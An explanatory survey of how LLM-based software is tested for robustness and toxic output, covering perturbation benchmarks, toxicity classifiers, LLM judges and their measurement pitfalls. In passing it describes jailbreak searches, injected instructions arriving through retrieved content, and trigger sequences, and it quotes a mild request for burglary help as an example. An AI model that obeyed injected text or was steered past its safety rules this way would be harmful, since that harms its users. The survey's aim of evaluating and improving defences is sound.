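# Testing the robustness of LLM-based software through prompts, and generating and detecting toxic prompts

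## LLM-based software, robustness and toxic prompts

LLM-based software is any application whose main decisions or outputs come from a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots are the most familiar example, but other applications sort news, judge the mood of financial reports, translate contracts or screen user comments, and users may not know that these applications use an LLM. Since the model takes in text and returns text, the obvious way to test such an application is to vary the input and look for wrong or harmful answers.

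Research in this area has two main strands. Studies of robustness test whether the software still gives the right answer when the wording of its input changes slightly. Studies of toxic prompts, which lead a model to produce offensive or dangerous output, cover how to generate these prompts for testing and how to detect them in use.

### How the software assembles its input

Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing*, describe two common designs, in which the application either calls a model directly through a programming interface (an API) or builds it into a longer pipeline. In both, a program usually supplies much of the model's input. Developers keep a template, a fixed text with gaps that the program fills at run time. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) presents a method for testing these templates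 and tries it on 46 of them.

A template for a cinema's website might begin "Decide if this review is positive or negative. Answer with one word", followed by a gap for the review. The fixed text is the instruction, and the review is the example, the text that the model has to work on. Together they form the overall input, which the model receives as one string.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark of altered instructions, write the overall input as [P, x], where P is the instruction, x is the example and the brackets stand for joining. They call P alone the prompt. Other authors use "prompt" for the whole string, which causes a fair amount of confusion. "Example" has a trap of its own: developers often add a few solved cases to show the model what they want, and most papers call those examples too. Zhu and colleagues write the longer input as [P, E, x], with E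 for the solved cases. ("Demonstrations" is a safer word for E.)

Real instructions are longer than the one in the cinema example. Xiao and colleagues' instruction for film reviews gives the model a role, describes the task and specifies the reply's format, including the number of decimal places. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) points out that complex applications also chain prompts, so each response depends on earlier inputs. A fault may therefore start several steps before the answer that reveals it. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), a study of LLM document workflows, separates tests of the model from tests of the system, because the system's behaviour also depends on how the program orders its calls, which tools it invokes and how it manages context. *PromptPex* (2025) contrasts prompts with ordinary code, noting that the same instruction can behave differently under another model.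 A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of instruction and model, and a developer who changes the model needs to rerun the tests.

### Tokens, embeddings, gradients and access

Before the model processes a text, a small program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's layers recalculate the embeddings one after another, taking the other tokens into account, and the model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each possible next token. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models*, used this to build a detector that takes the embedding of a text's last token as a summary of the whole text.

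A gradient measures how much the output would change if some number inside the model changed slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. A tester can instead compute gradients for the input. The gradient at a token's embedding gives the direction in which a small change would most raise the probability of, for example, a wrong label. Tokens are discrete, so the tester cannot apply that small change directly and has to find a real token whose embedding lies roughly in that direction, substitute it, and run the model to see if the swap worked.

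A tester's options therefore depend on their access to the model. Black-box access provides only outputs, white-box access provides all weights and gradients, and grey-box access provides some internal values. Xiao and colleagues test with black-box access because most applications reach their model through an API. Zhu and colleagues chose methods that need no gradients so that they could test proprietary models as well as open ones. Liu and colleagues call their detector grey-box because it uses embeddings that the model already produces while generating a reply.

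The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Liu and colleagues class a perplexity filter as white-box. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, and a tester can calculate it from token probabilities alone, without gradients. Xiao and colleagues guide a black-box search by the model's confidence in the correct label, which they get by instructing the model to write it in its reply. This figure may not match the probability that the model computes internally.

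### What robustness means

*BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a general definition of robustness from an IEEE vocabulary of software engineering, as the "degree to which a system, product or component performs specified functions under specified conditions" over a specified period. This wording would fit reliability equally well, since it doesn't mention unusual or hostile input. The paper's working definition comes instead from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a change that people barely notice but that alters a neural network's answer.

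In the notation of Xiao and colleagues, lightly simplified, the tester starts from an input x, with f(x) for the model's answer, and looks for a changed input x′ that solves

minimise ‖x, x′‖ subject to x′ ∈ C(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The term ‖x, x′‖ is the size of the change, for instance the share of words replaced. C(x) is the set of changes the tester permits. Testers typically forbid changes to very common words such as "the" and cap the share of words that may change. The goal is to find the smallest permitted change that produces a different answer.

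The formula leaves out the most important condition, which is that x′ must have the same correct answer as x. If y(x) denotes the correct answer for x, a model is robust if f(x′) = f(x) = y(x) whenever y(x′) = y(x). No program can check y(x′) = y(x) directly, because a program that could would make the model unnecessary. The rules in C(x) are used as a substitute, but they mostly concern the surface of the text, so a change can satisfy all of them and still reverse the meaning. The formula would also count a change from a wrong answer to the right one, unless the tester starts from inputs that the model already gets right.

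*ABFS*, by the group's Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), measures robustness in this sense by how much less accurate the software is on altered inputs than on the originals. A larger drop means the software is less robust.

### Wrong decisions and harmful output

In the standard example, from finance, an analyst asks ChatGPT to label the sentiment of a market text, and it replies "negative" with a stated confidence of 91%. When Xiao and colleagues replace "want" with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions", the reply changes to "positive", with a stated confidence of 96%. They hold that the meaning has not changed, so one of the two labels must be wrong.

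That is mostly right, though the example is less clean than it looks. "Hope" is a warmer word than "want", and a discussion is friendlier than a debate, so both replacements push the tone the way the label moved. Two mild nudges still seem a poor reason to go from 91% negative to 96% positive. The companion example in *ABFS* is much weaker. There the change that turns "positive" into "negative" includes replacing "boosting" with "dampening", which is close to an antonym, and the new label may simply be correct. (The paper itself concedes that the kinds of edit in its example work against the goal of leaving the meaning alone.)

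Such errors can have serious consequences in translation. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, small wording changes in the instruction and in a contract clause led translation software to turn a permission to terminate into an obligation to terminate. Ordinary users vary their wording all the time, so this can happen without an attack.

Testing for harmful output has a different aim, which is to find out whether any input will make the model produce abuse or help with something dangerous, but it uses many of the same methods. Xiao and colleagues use beam search, which keeps several promising candidates at each step, to find label flips. They cite work by Sadasivan and colleagues that uses beam search to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own safety rules. Synonym replacement is also used for both purposes.

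Unlike a robustness test, which needs an original input with a known answer and an altered version that keeps its meaning, a search for harmful output can use any prompt, because the result depends on the output. Rare failures can also matter more. A classifier that fails on one review in a thousand is good, but a children's tutor that produces one obscene reply in a thousand is probably not fit for release. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which traces outputs back to the parts of the prompt that caused them, drew 100 samples per prompt in its toxicity study instead of its usual 10, because toxic replies had become too rare to measure with 10.

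A test's subject matter does not determine its aim. If an LLM-based comment filter accepts an insult after someone misspells it, the text is toxic, but the failure is the filter's wrong decision, so a robustness test is appropriate.

### Three meanings of "toxic prompt"

The phrase "toxic prompt" covers at least three things in the literature: text that is itself offensive, text that looks harmless but draws an offensive continuation, and a request for harmful help. Three mild inputs show how far apart these are:

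- "My brother called me an idiot again. How do I tell him that it hurts?"
- "The two drivers got out of their cars, and the taller one shouted:"
- "Could you kindly explain how to get into my neighbour's house while he is on holiday?"

The message about the brother contains an insult but makes no harmful request. The scene with the drivers contains no offensive words but could lead a model to produce them. The question about the neighbour is polite but asks for help with a burglary.

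Suppose a developer installs a classifier that gives each incoming text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, based on how abusive its wording is. It may well wrongly flag the prompt about the hurt sibling and pass the other two. Moving the classifier to the output helps with the prompt about the drivers, because it can catch the tirade. It doesn't help with the burglary prompt, because a calm list of steps contains no abuse and scores near 0. Training the model to refuse criminal requests deals with the burglary prompt but doesn't prevent the tirade. A good result on one of these prompts is therefore very little evidence of how the software will handle the other two.

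Published work confuses different meanings of "toxic prompt". Liu and colleagues define toxic prompts by their effect, as inputs that cause a model to give harmful, unethical or inappropriate responses. But they also call their opening example toxic, even though the model blocks it, so in practice they classify prompts by what they request. In the same passage they cite RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020 to measure how readily models produce toxic text without being asked for it, which is a different problem from users requesting harmful content.

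Defining toxic prompts by their effect also means that a prompt can stop being toxic when the model changes. The RealToxicityPrompts dataset mixes neutral prompts with ones that had produced toxic output under some conditions. When *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* ran a selection of these prompts on more recent models, most never produced a toxic reply, though some still did. A prompt's label in an old dataset is therefore weak evidence of how current models will respond to it.

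The choice of score can also bias comparisons between methods. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) presents EvoTox, which searches for fluent prompts that elicit toxic text, and compares it with prompts from MaliciousInstruct, a collection of harmful requests. If the score is the toxicity of the reply, a model that calmly complies with a harmful request scores low. The comparison then favours prompts written to elicit abuse, regardless of how well the search works.

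### Prompt-oriented and example-oriented testing

Xiao's group sorts earlier robustness research by which part of the input the tester changes. Prompt-oriented testing changes only the instruction, while example-oriented testing changes only the example. In the cinema's template, a typo in "Decide if this review is positive" is a prompt-oriented change, and a typo in the review is an example-oriented one.

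Zhu and colleagues argue that a flawed instruction does more damage than an altered example, because it can spoil the answers to all the examples it is used with rather than just one. That is true where the two errors are equally likely. But in many applications a developer writes the instruction once and can test it before release, while strangers supply new examples every day.

Xiao and colleagues claim that existing research "predominantly" tests prompts, and repeat in *ABFS* that most research does, but they give no count. Their review of the field in the 2024 paper describes four works that test prompts and four that test examples. The claim therefore seems to depend on the many jailbreak studies they also cite, which have a different aim from robustness testing. A year earlier, Zhu and colleagues had called robustness to altered prompts "largely unexplored" and pointed to existing datasets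 of altered examples. Jailbreak research may since have made prompt testing more common, but the claim looks unproven for robustness in the narrow sense.

The sorting is also inconsistent. GLUE-X and BOSS are both benchmarks of out-of-distribution robustness, which test models on data unlike their training data, but GLUE-X appears under prompts and BOSS under examples. In *ABFS*, the prompt-oriented group includes a detector by Liu and colleagues, which is not a testing method, and a method by Zhang and colleagues that generates trigger sequences, short strings that push a model towards a chosen output. The title of Zhang's paper refers to content poisoning in LLM-powered applications, which suggests tampering with material the application reads rather than with its instruction.

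Some inputs don't fit clearly into the scheme. Demonstrations appear next to the instruction but look like examples. A chat message such as "What should I cook tonight?" contains only an instruction. Retrieved documents are even harder to classify. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* cites attacks in which the hostile text arrives inside retrieved content or a tool's response. That text is data by position, yet the model may follow it as an instruction. Even a plain instruction has parts, and Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Heterogeneous Adversarial Robustness of Dissected Prompt in Large Language Models*, object that existing studies treat prompts as flat text and overlook their internal structure.

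Xiao's group responds by altering the whole input, instruction and example together. They support this choice by citing Zverev and colleagues, who found that models struggle to separate the two. However, altering both makes failures harder to trace. If a changed word in the instruction and another in the review jointly flip a label, the tester knows that the application failed, but has to undo each change in turn and rerun the test to learn which part to repair.

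## Deciding what counts as a failure

Whichever part of the input a tester changes, they need a way to decide whether the new output is a failure, which software testers call an oracle. An oracle can be a list of correct answers, a classifier, another language model or a person. Each is prone to different kinds of errors, which directly affect the failure rate that a study reports.

For classification, known labels are enough to identify failures. The cinema's test reviews are labeled "positive" or "negative", so a short program can compare each reply with the label. Some reviews will have wrong labels, and some replies won't fit the format. If the prompt requires one word and the model outputs "mostly positive", the tester can accept the reply, reject it or count it separately, and should report which they chose.

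An open-ended prompt has no single correct answer to compare the output with. One workaround that takes little compute is to search the output for certain phrases, such as stock refusals. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tried both a phrase detector and a judging model on replies to harmful requests. The detector labelled fewer than 1% of the replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Testers therefore mostly use a toxicity classifier, a judging model or people.

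### What a toxicity classifier measures

The usual classifier has been Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017 and that scores short texts for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition suits the comment sections Jigsaw built the tool for, but researchers have also used the tool to evaluate language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) counts 241 papers that use or study the service, 61 of which use it this way.

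There is some disagreement about what the number means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as a probability of toxicity, since Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, which no real collection resembles. The difference is large. On such a dataset, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. If only 2% of the texts in a real collection are toxic, the odds start at 2 to 98 instead of even, and the same evidence raises them to 18 to 98, a probability of about 16%. (This assumes that the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset.)

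Perspective also scores text without information about its speaker, target or conversation. Hartmann and colleagues recount that it tends to score reclaimed slurs, African-American English and replies that argue against hate as toxic, and that an early version did the same to "I am a gay man". It often misses implied hatred. Outside English, it makes errors in both directions. It rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, but it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

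These errors don't cancel out. A model that quotes the insults when summarising a harassment complaint will look more toxic than it is, and one that demeans people politely will look less toxic. A company that compares the German and English versions of its chatbot may find a difference that comes only from the classifier. A developer who tunes a model to lower its score could remove harmless mentions of minorities but leave the implied insults.

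Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against their own judgement on two small samples. They agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The classifier was weaker on machine-written text, which is what testers need it to classify.

### RealToxicityPrompts

To build their dataset for measuring unrequested toxicity, Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each sentence with Perspective. A random sample would have contained few toxic sentences because they are rare on the web, so the team drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score bands of equal width. They then cut each of the 100,000 sentences in half, used the first half as a prompt and scored the halves separately. About 22,000 prompts were toxic, with a score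 of at least 0.5, and 77,000 were non-toxic.

At least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts, over a third, must be openings of sentences that Perspective rated as toxic once complete, though, because half of the complete sentences scored 0.5 or more and only 22,000 of the prompts did. These prompts are therefore not a sample of ordinary text, and a model that continues the openings of toxic sentences in the style of the web has a good chance of writing something toxic. Rates measured on this dataset probably overstate how often the same model would produce toxic text from everyday input.

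The experiment covered five models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of a model called CTRL. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. If s(i, j) is the toxicity score of continuation j for prompt i, the two measures are:

- expected maximum toxicity: the average over all prompts i of the highest s(i, j) among the 25
- toxicity probability: the share of prompts i for which at least one s(i, j) reaches 0.5

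Toxicity probability is the share of prompts that led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.60 on non-toxic prompts. Expected maximum toxicity on the non-toxic prompts ranged from 0.49 to 0.58. GPT-3's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.50, which means that half of those prompts led to toxic text at least once, not that half of its outputs were toxic.

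### How the number of samples changes the result

Suppose each of k continuations has the same chance p of being toxic, independently of the others. The chance that none is toxic is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is toxic is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 2% and k = 25, this is about 40%.

| Chance per continuation | At least one in 5 | At least one in 25 | At least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
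| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 40% | 87% |

A toxicity probability is therefore close to meaningless without the number of samples. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, uses prompts from the same dataset but generates only five continuations for each, so a model with a 2% chance of producing a toxic continuation each time would score about 10% there and about 40% under the original protocol. Expected maximum toxicity has the same problem, because the highest score tends to rise as the tester draws more samples.

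The formula can also be used to estimate the risk per continuation from the toxicity probability. GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.48, which corresponds to a 2.6% chance per continuation if all prompts are equally risky. Because some prompts are riskier than others, and a prompt that yields ten toxic continuations counts only once, the true average must be higher. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication on GPT-2, found that 4.2% of continuations from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. If all prompts were equally risky, that rate would give a 66% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. The gap between 66% and 48% suggests that a minority of prompts cause much of the toxic text, though the two studies may also differ in their prompts and scoring.

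Taking the worst of 25 continuations also magnifies the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never writes anything toxic will still show a toxicity probability of 22%.

If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate could still be about 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. For some uses, 1% is too high. *GLaM* (2021), a Google paper on an early large model, says that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be "very problematic for applications".

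The bound holds only for the inputs that the tester sampled. Running 12 prompts 25 times each gives 300 outputs, but little evidence about a thirteenth prompt. If the tester switches off the randomness in the model's choice of words, repeated runs give nearly the same output and add almost no evidence. If the oracle catches only half of the failures, the failure rate could still be about 2% after 300 runs with no detected failures. Even with the 100 runs per prompt in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, a prompt that never produced a toxic reply could still have a 3% rate.

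### Rates in newer models

In January 2026, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu reported results for seven open models in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*. They gave the models toxic and non-toxic prompts from DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark, and scored the output with Perspective. According to *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a program for verifying model behaviour, DecodingTrust's 1,196 challenging toxic prompts were selected from the 2020 dataset RealToxicityPrompts. "Instruct" marks models that developers trained further to follow instructions.

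| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| Bloom 7B | 95.6% | 10.3% |
| Mistral MoE 8x7B | 87.0% | 5.9% |

The further training helps much more on harmless prompts than on toxic ones, but the absolute numbers are harder to use. Zhang and colleagues describe "toxicity probability" as an average toxicity score. That can't be right, because Mistral 7B's figure on toxic prompts is 99.5% while its expected maximum is only 0.86, and an average can't exceed the maximum. The figures look more like the share of prompts or outputs above a threshold, but they don't report the number of continuations per prompt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's figure of 62.8% would be the rate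 per continuation if it wrote one for each prompt, but that rate could be as low as 4% if it wrote 25.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for features of prompts that lead to toxic output. They kept the cases where the output scored at least 0.8 and used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each token contributed. Among the influential tokens in the prompts, 25% were nouns and 14% verbs, and 34% were the grammatical root of a sentence, usually its main verb. They conclude that short, direct sentences and nouns, especially those naming groups of people, drive toxic output.

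This seems too strong, because nouns are common in any English text, and the study gives neither their share of all tokens in the prompts nor a comparison with prompts that produced harmless output. The figure for roots also looks high, since a sentence of a dozen words has only one root. Some of the published tags are odd, such as a plain verb tagged as a proper noun, so the team may have run the parser on extracted fragments instead of whole sentences. This would inflate the count, because a word parsed on its own becomes its own root. The more believable finding, from reading the outputs, is that models tended to continue the kind of abuse that the prompt had started.

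How toxic a model looks depends heavily on the prompts. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) stress-tested four small instruction-trained models with prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of subtler hateful statements. It reports toxic ratios of 34% to 40%, including 39.5% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The same model scored 2.6% and 62.8% on the two DecodingTrust sets. The studies may measure toxicity differently, but Zhang and colleagues' own two figures show how much the prompts alone can change the result. All of these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the large commercial models of late 2026.

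Some studies report an average score instead of a rate. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 20 tokens for each of the dataset's hardest prompts and averaged the scores from Detoxify, an open classifier. An average of 0.3 could mean that nearly a third of the outputs are plainly abusive or that all of them are slightly rude. These averages are useful for ranking the models within the study, but they aren't comparable with any of the figures above.

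### The retirement of Perspective API

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February 2026, so as of October, only research groups that already have access can use Perspective to score text.

Comparisons across years were already unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the 2020 dataset in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the texts were the same. (The paper reports a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%.) Rescoring the stored outputs of the 37 models in HELM changed the toxic share for 13 of them and the rank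 of 24, with one OpenAI model rising from 35th to 23rd. A researcher who scored a new model in 2023 and compared it with published figures from 2020 would have seen an apparent improvement that came partly from changes to the classifier.

After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat such a check. Hartmann and colleagues have preserved the old measurements by publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive can't be used to score a new model's output. To compare a new model with an old one, a tester will need the old model's outputs, so that one classifier can score both sets. Pozzobon and colleagues had already recommended publishing outputs for this reason, and where earlier researchers didn't do so, the comparison can no longer be made.

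The replacements also have weaknesses. Detoxify learned from datasets that Jigsaw released, so it inherits much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its name can change, which is the same problem again. Guard models such as Llama Guard, which are language models trained to classify unsafe text, take their definition of harm from a written policy. Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers rarely record these policies carefully. This seems fixable, since a tester can publish the policy along with the exact version of an open model.

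Using a fixed version of a classifier makes results repeatable, but they can still be wrong. *BEAVER* uses Detoxify because it always gives the same text the same score, and counts a reply as a failure if any opening portion of it scores 0.5 or more. A reply that quotes an insult in order to reject it could therefore fail as soon as the quotation ends, and it would fail every time it was scored.

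Testers should also avoid using one classifier for both training and grading. Hartmann and colleagues describe models that learned from Perspective's labels and then did well on benchmarks scored by Perspective, since the errors on both sides matched. Singh and colleagues take a sensible precaution here, using one classifier to find the internal patterns they want to suppress and a different one to measure the result. (EvoTox, the prompt search from 2025, uses a classifier's score as its target, so the same worry applies to it.)

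### Language models as judges

*TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, replaces Perspective with a language model as judge, because Perspective's API can change between versions. A judge running on a company's servers can change too, so this solves the problem only if the tester can keep the judge on one version. More importantly, a language model can answer a written question that a toxicity classifier can't, such as whether a reply gives operationally useful harmful content. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the original harmful request with each reply and judged the reply on this question.

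The study checked its judge against one person, who labelled 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement on unsafe replies had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is calculated as (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the opposite when it audited judges on the output of jailbreak attacks. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one judge had considered harmful, and found only 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper's text says 78% were harmful, but the counts show that 78% were harmless.) On a balanced subset of these outputs, four other judges performed close to random guessing.

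The two results are compatible. The audit covered only outputs that one judge had already labeled harmful, rightly or wrongly, which leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. It also used safety classifiers older than Claude Sonnet 4.6. "Coin flip" therefore describes how judges perform on these hard cases, not on all output. But attack research depends on exactly these cases, because it counts a success whenever the judge labels an output harmful. One attack in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to err. When the audit multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of "harmful" verdicts that people confirmed, the attack that had ranked best in one comparison ranked worst.

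Adding more judges doesn't reliably help, because on several types of request the audited judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Raw agreement can also make a judge look more consistent than it is. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on the same replies in six languages. On financial and other regulated advice, a judge called Command-A gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.7% of the time, yet its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. If a judge calls 99% of replies safe in each language, its verdicts in two languages will match about 98% of the time even if they are unrelated. The few "unsafe" verdicts are the ones that matter, and they mostly fell on different replies in different languages. Judges were more consistent on violent requests, where the model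 usually refused. The study had no human labels, so it measures consistency, not accuracy, and some of the differences may come from machine translation.

Language can also affect the measured failure rate, because a judge may discard more replies in one language than in another. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labelled replies as safe, unsafe or invalid. It marked no English replies as invalid but 94 of 311 in Swahili. It marked 129 Swahili replies as unsafe, which is 41% of all Swahili replies but 59% of the valid ones. In the paper's sample of 300 replies, people judged 136 unsafe and GPT-4o judged 150 unsafe, but these similar totals don't show that they flagged the same replies.

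### Human labels

These studies check everything else against human judgement, but human labellers also need a definition of failure. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they rated the model's willingness to comply, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it wouldn't run. *Single Canonical Prompts* required the content to be operationally useful. The same broken program could therefore count as a failure in one study and not in the other, without anyone making a mistake. Labellers' backgrounds also influence what they find offensive, and Hartmann and colleagues recommend that a score show how far people agree instead of hiding the disagreement in an average. Human labelling is also limited by its cost and by the psychological harm of reading abuse all day, which Pozzobon and colleagues give as a reason for automating the work.

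A small number of human labels can correct the failure rate that an automatic oracle reports, provided people also read some of the outputs it passed. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 replies as toxic, or 5%. People read all 50 and confirm 30. They then read a random 200 of the other 950 and find 2 toxic replies, which suggests 9 or 10 among the 950. The corrected estimate is about 40 toxic replies in 1,000, or 4%. The audit of judges had labels only for flagged outputs, so it could estimate how often a "harmful" verdict was wrong but not how many harmful replies its first judge had missed.

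## Perturbing the instruction

With a reliable oracle, a developer can begin with prompt-oriented tests, which change only the instruction. PromptRobust is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Zhu and colleagues released it in 2023 as PromptBench. Their July 2024 revision alters instructions at four levels, from changing single characters to rewriting the whole instruction.

### Four levels of change

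The benchmark uses seven tools, most of which earlier researchers built to alter examples. Altering one harmless instruction illustrates what each tool does. The original is "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to {}:", and a program fills in the braces.

| Level | Tool | Change to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "instructorr" for "instructor", "answers" for "answer" |
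| Character | DeepWordBug | "iestructor" for "instructor", "answex" for "answer" |
| Word | TextFooler | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" |
| Word | BertAttack | "sum" for "answer" |
| Sentence | CheckList | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" before the braces |
| Sentence | StressTest | adds "and false is not true" before the braces |
| Semantic | Translation | "Compute the result of {}." |

The character-level tools imitate typos, and the word-level tools swap in synonyms or words that fit the context. The sentence-level tools add irrelevant text, either a random string or a truism. For the semantic level, GPT-4 wrote versions of the instructions in six languages, including Chinese and Arabic, and Google Translate turned them into English. The translated instructions are meant to imitate how people from different countries phrase a request.

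The changes aren't random slips. Zhu and colleagues look for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y) subject to δ ∈ C.

The sum runs over every example x in the dataset with its correct answer y, L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and C is again the set of permitted changes. The search produces a single altered instruction that spoils as many answers as possible, and it takes about 100 passes through the dataset on average. Zhu and colleagues say they aim to simulate mistakes that users plausibly make, but their results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary mistake, because users don't test many typos and keep the most damaging one.

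### Tasks, models and the performance drop rate

The benchmark has 13 datasets for eight tasks: sentiment analysis, grammar checking, detecting duplicate sentences, natural language inference (deciding if one sentence follows from another), multiple-choice knowledge questions, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. Zhu and colleagues began with nine models and dropped three that could barely do some of the tasks even with unaltered instructions. For each dataset, they prepared 40 instructions of four kinds, which either state the task or give the model a role, with or without three demonstrations. They then altered the best three of each kind with each of the seven tools, which gives 84 altered instructions per dataset and model.

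The total for 13 datasets and five models is 5,460. Vicuna and Llama 2 gave meaningless output on four datasets, which removes 672 and leaves the 4,788 that the paper reports. The formula in the paper's footnote subtracts three times as many, so it doesn't give that total. Running the search on GPT-4, the sixth model, was too expensive, so the team gave it the instructions they had found for ChatGPT.

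Since the tasks use different scores, such as accuracy for classification and BLEU for translation, Zhu and colleagues needed a common measure. Their performance drop rate is

1 − (score with the altered instruction) / (score with the original instruction).

If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.63, the drop rate is 1 − 0.63/0.90 = 0.30. The model has lost 30% of its original accuracy, or 27 percentage points. A negative drop rate means the altered instruction worked better than the original.

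Word-level changes reduced performance the most, with average drop rates of 0.31 for TextFooler and 0.33 for BertAttack. The paper's introduction gives 39%, which doesn't match its results. The semantic rewrites averaged 0.22, the character-level tools 0.17 and 0.21, and the sentence-level tools 0.11 and 0.12.

Drop rates varied much more between models than between levels. The average was 0.69 for Vicuna, 0.51 for Llama 2, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.13 for Flan-T5-large, and 0.08 for both Flan-UL2 and GPT-4. Flan-T5-large is the smallest of the six, so size alone doesn't explain robustness. Demonstrations helped, as instructions with three of them had an average drop rate of 0.21, compared with 0.33 or 0.34 for instructions without any.

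GPT-4's figure isn't comparable with the others, because the team didn't search for altered instructions that worked against it specifically. Altered instructions transfer poorly between models. BertAttack's changes caused a performance drop of 0.21 in Flan-T5-large when the tool searched against that model, but only 0.05 when the team reused the changes that had most damaged ChatGPT. GPT-4 may well be more robust than ChatGPT, but this experiment can't show by how much.

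Training models to follow instructions also seems to help. Zhu and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 withstood altered instructions better than the untuned ones, and *LANTERN* (2026), a benchmark of noisy and transformed tasks, reports the same pattern. Llama models fluctuated the most in LANTERN, with an average accuracy drop of about 4%. This is much smaller than Llama 2's 0.51, but the two benchmarks test different models and make different changes.

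### What the ratio hides

A low original score can make the drop rate misleading. On MNLI, an inference dataset with three possible answers, Vicuna's average accuracy with unaltered instructions was 12.9%, and its drop rate was 0.67. ChatGPT started at 76.7% and had a drop rate of 0.13. These drop rates make Vicuna look about five times as fragile as ChatGPT, but Vicuna lost roughly 9 percentage points and ChatGPT roughly 10. The point losses are estimates, since the original accuracies may cover more instructions than the altered ones.

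Vicuna's accuracy was suspiciously low even before the prompts were perturbed. On SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews, it scored 21%, while always answering "positive" would score about 50%. A model that scores so far below that is probably failing to give either label in a form that the scorer recognises. Much of Vicuna's drop may therefore come from replies in the wrong format, which the ratio doesn't distinguish from wrong judgements.

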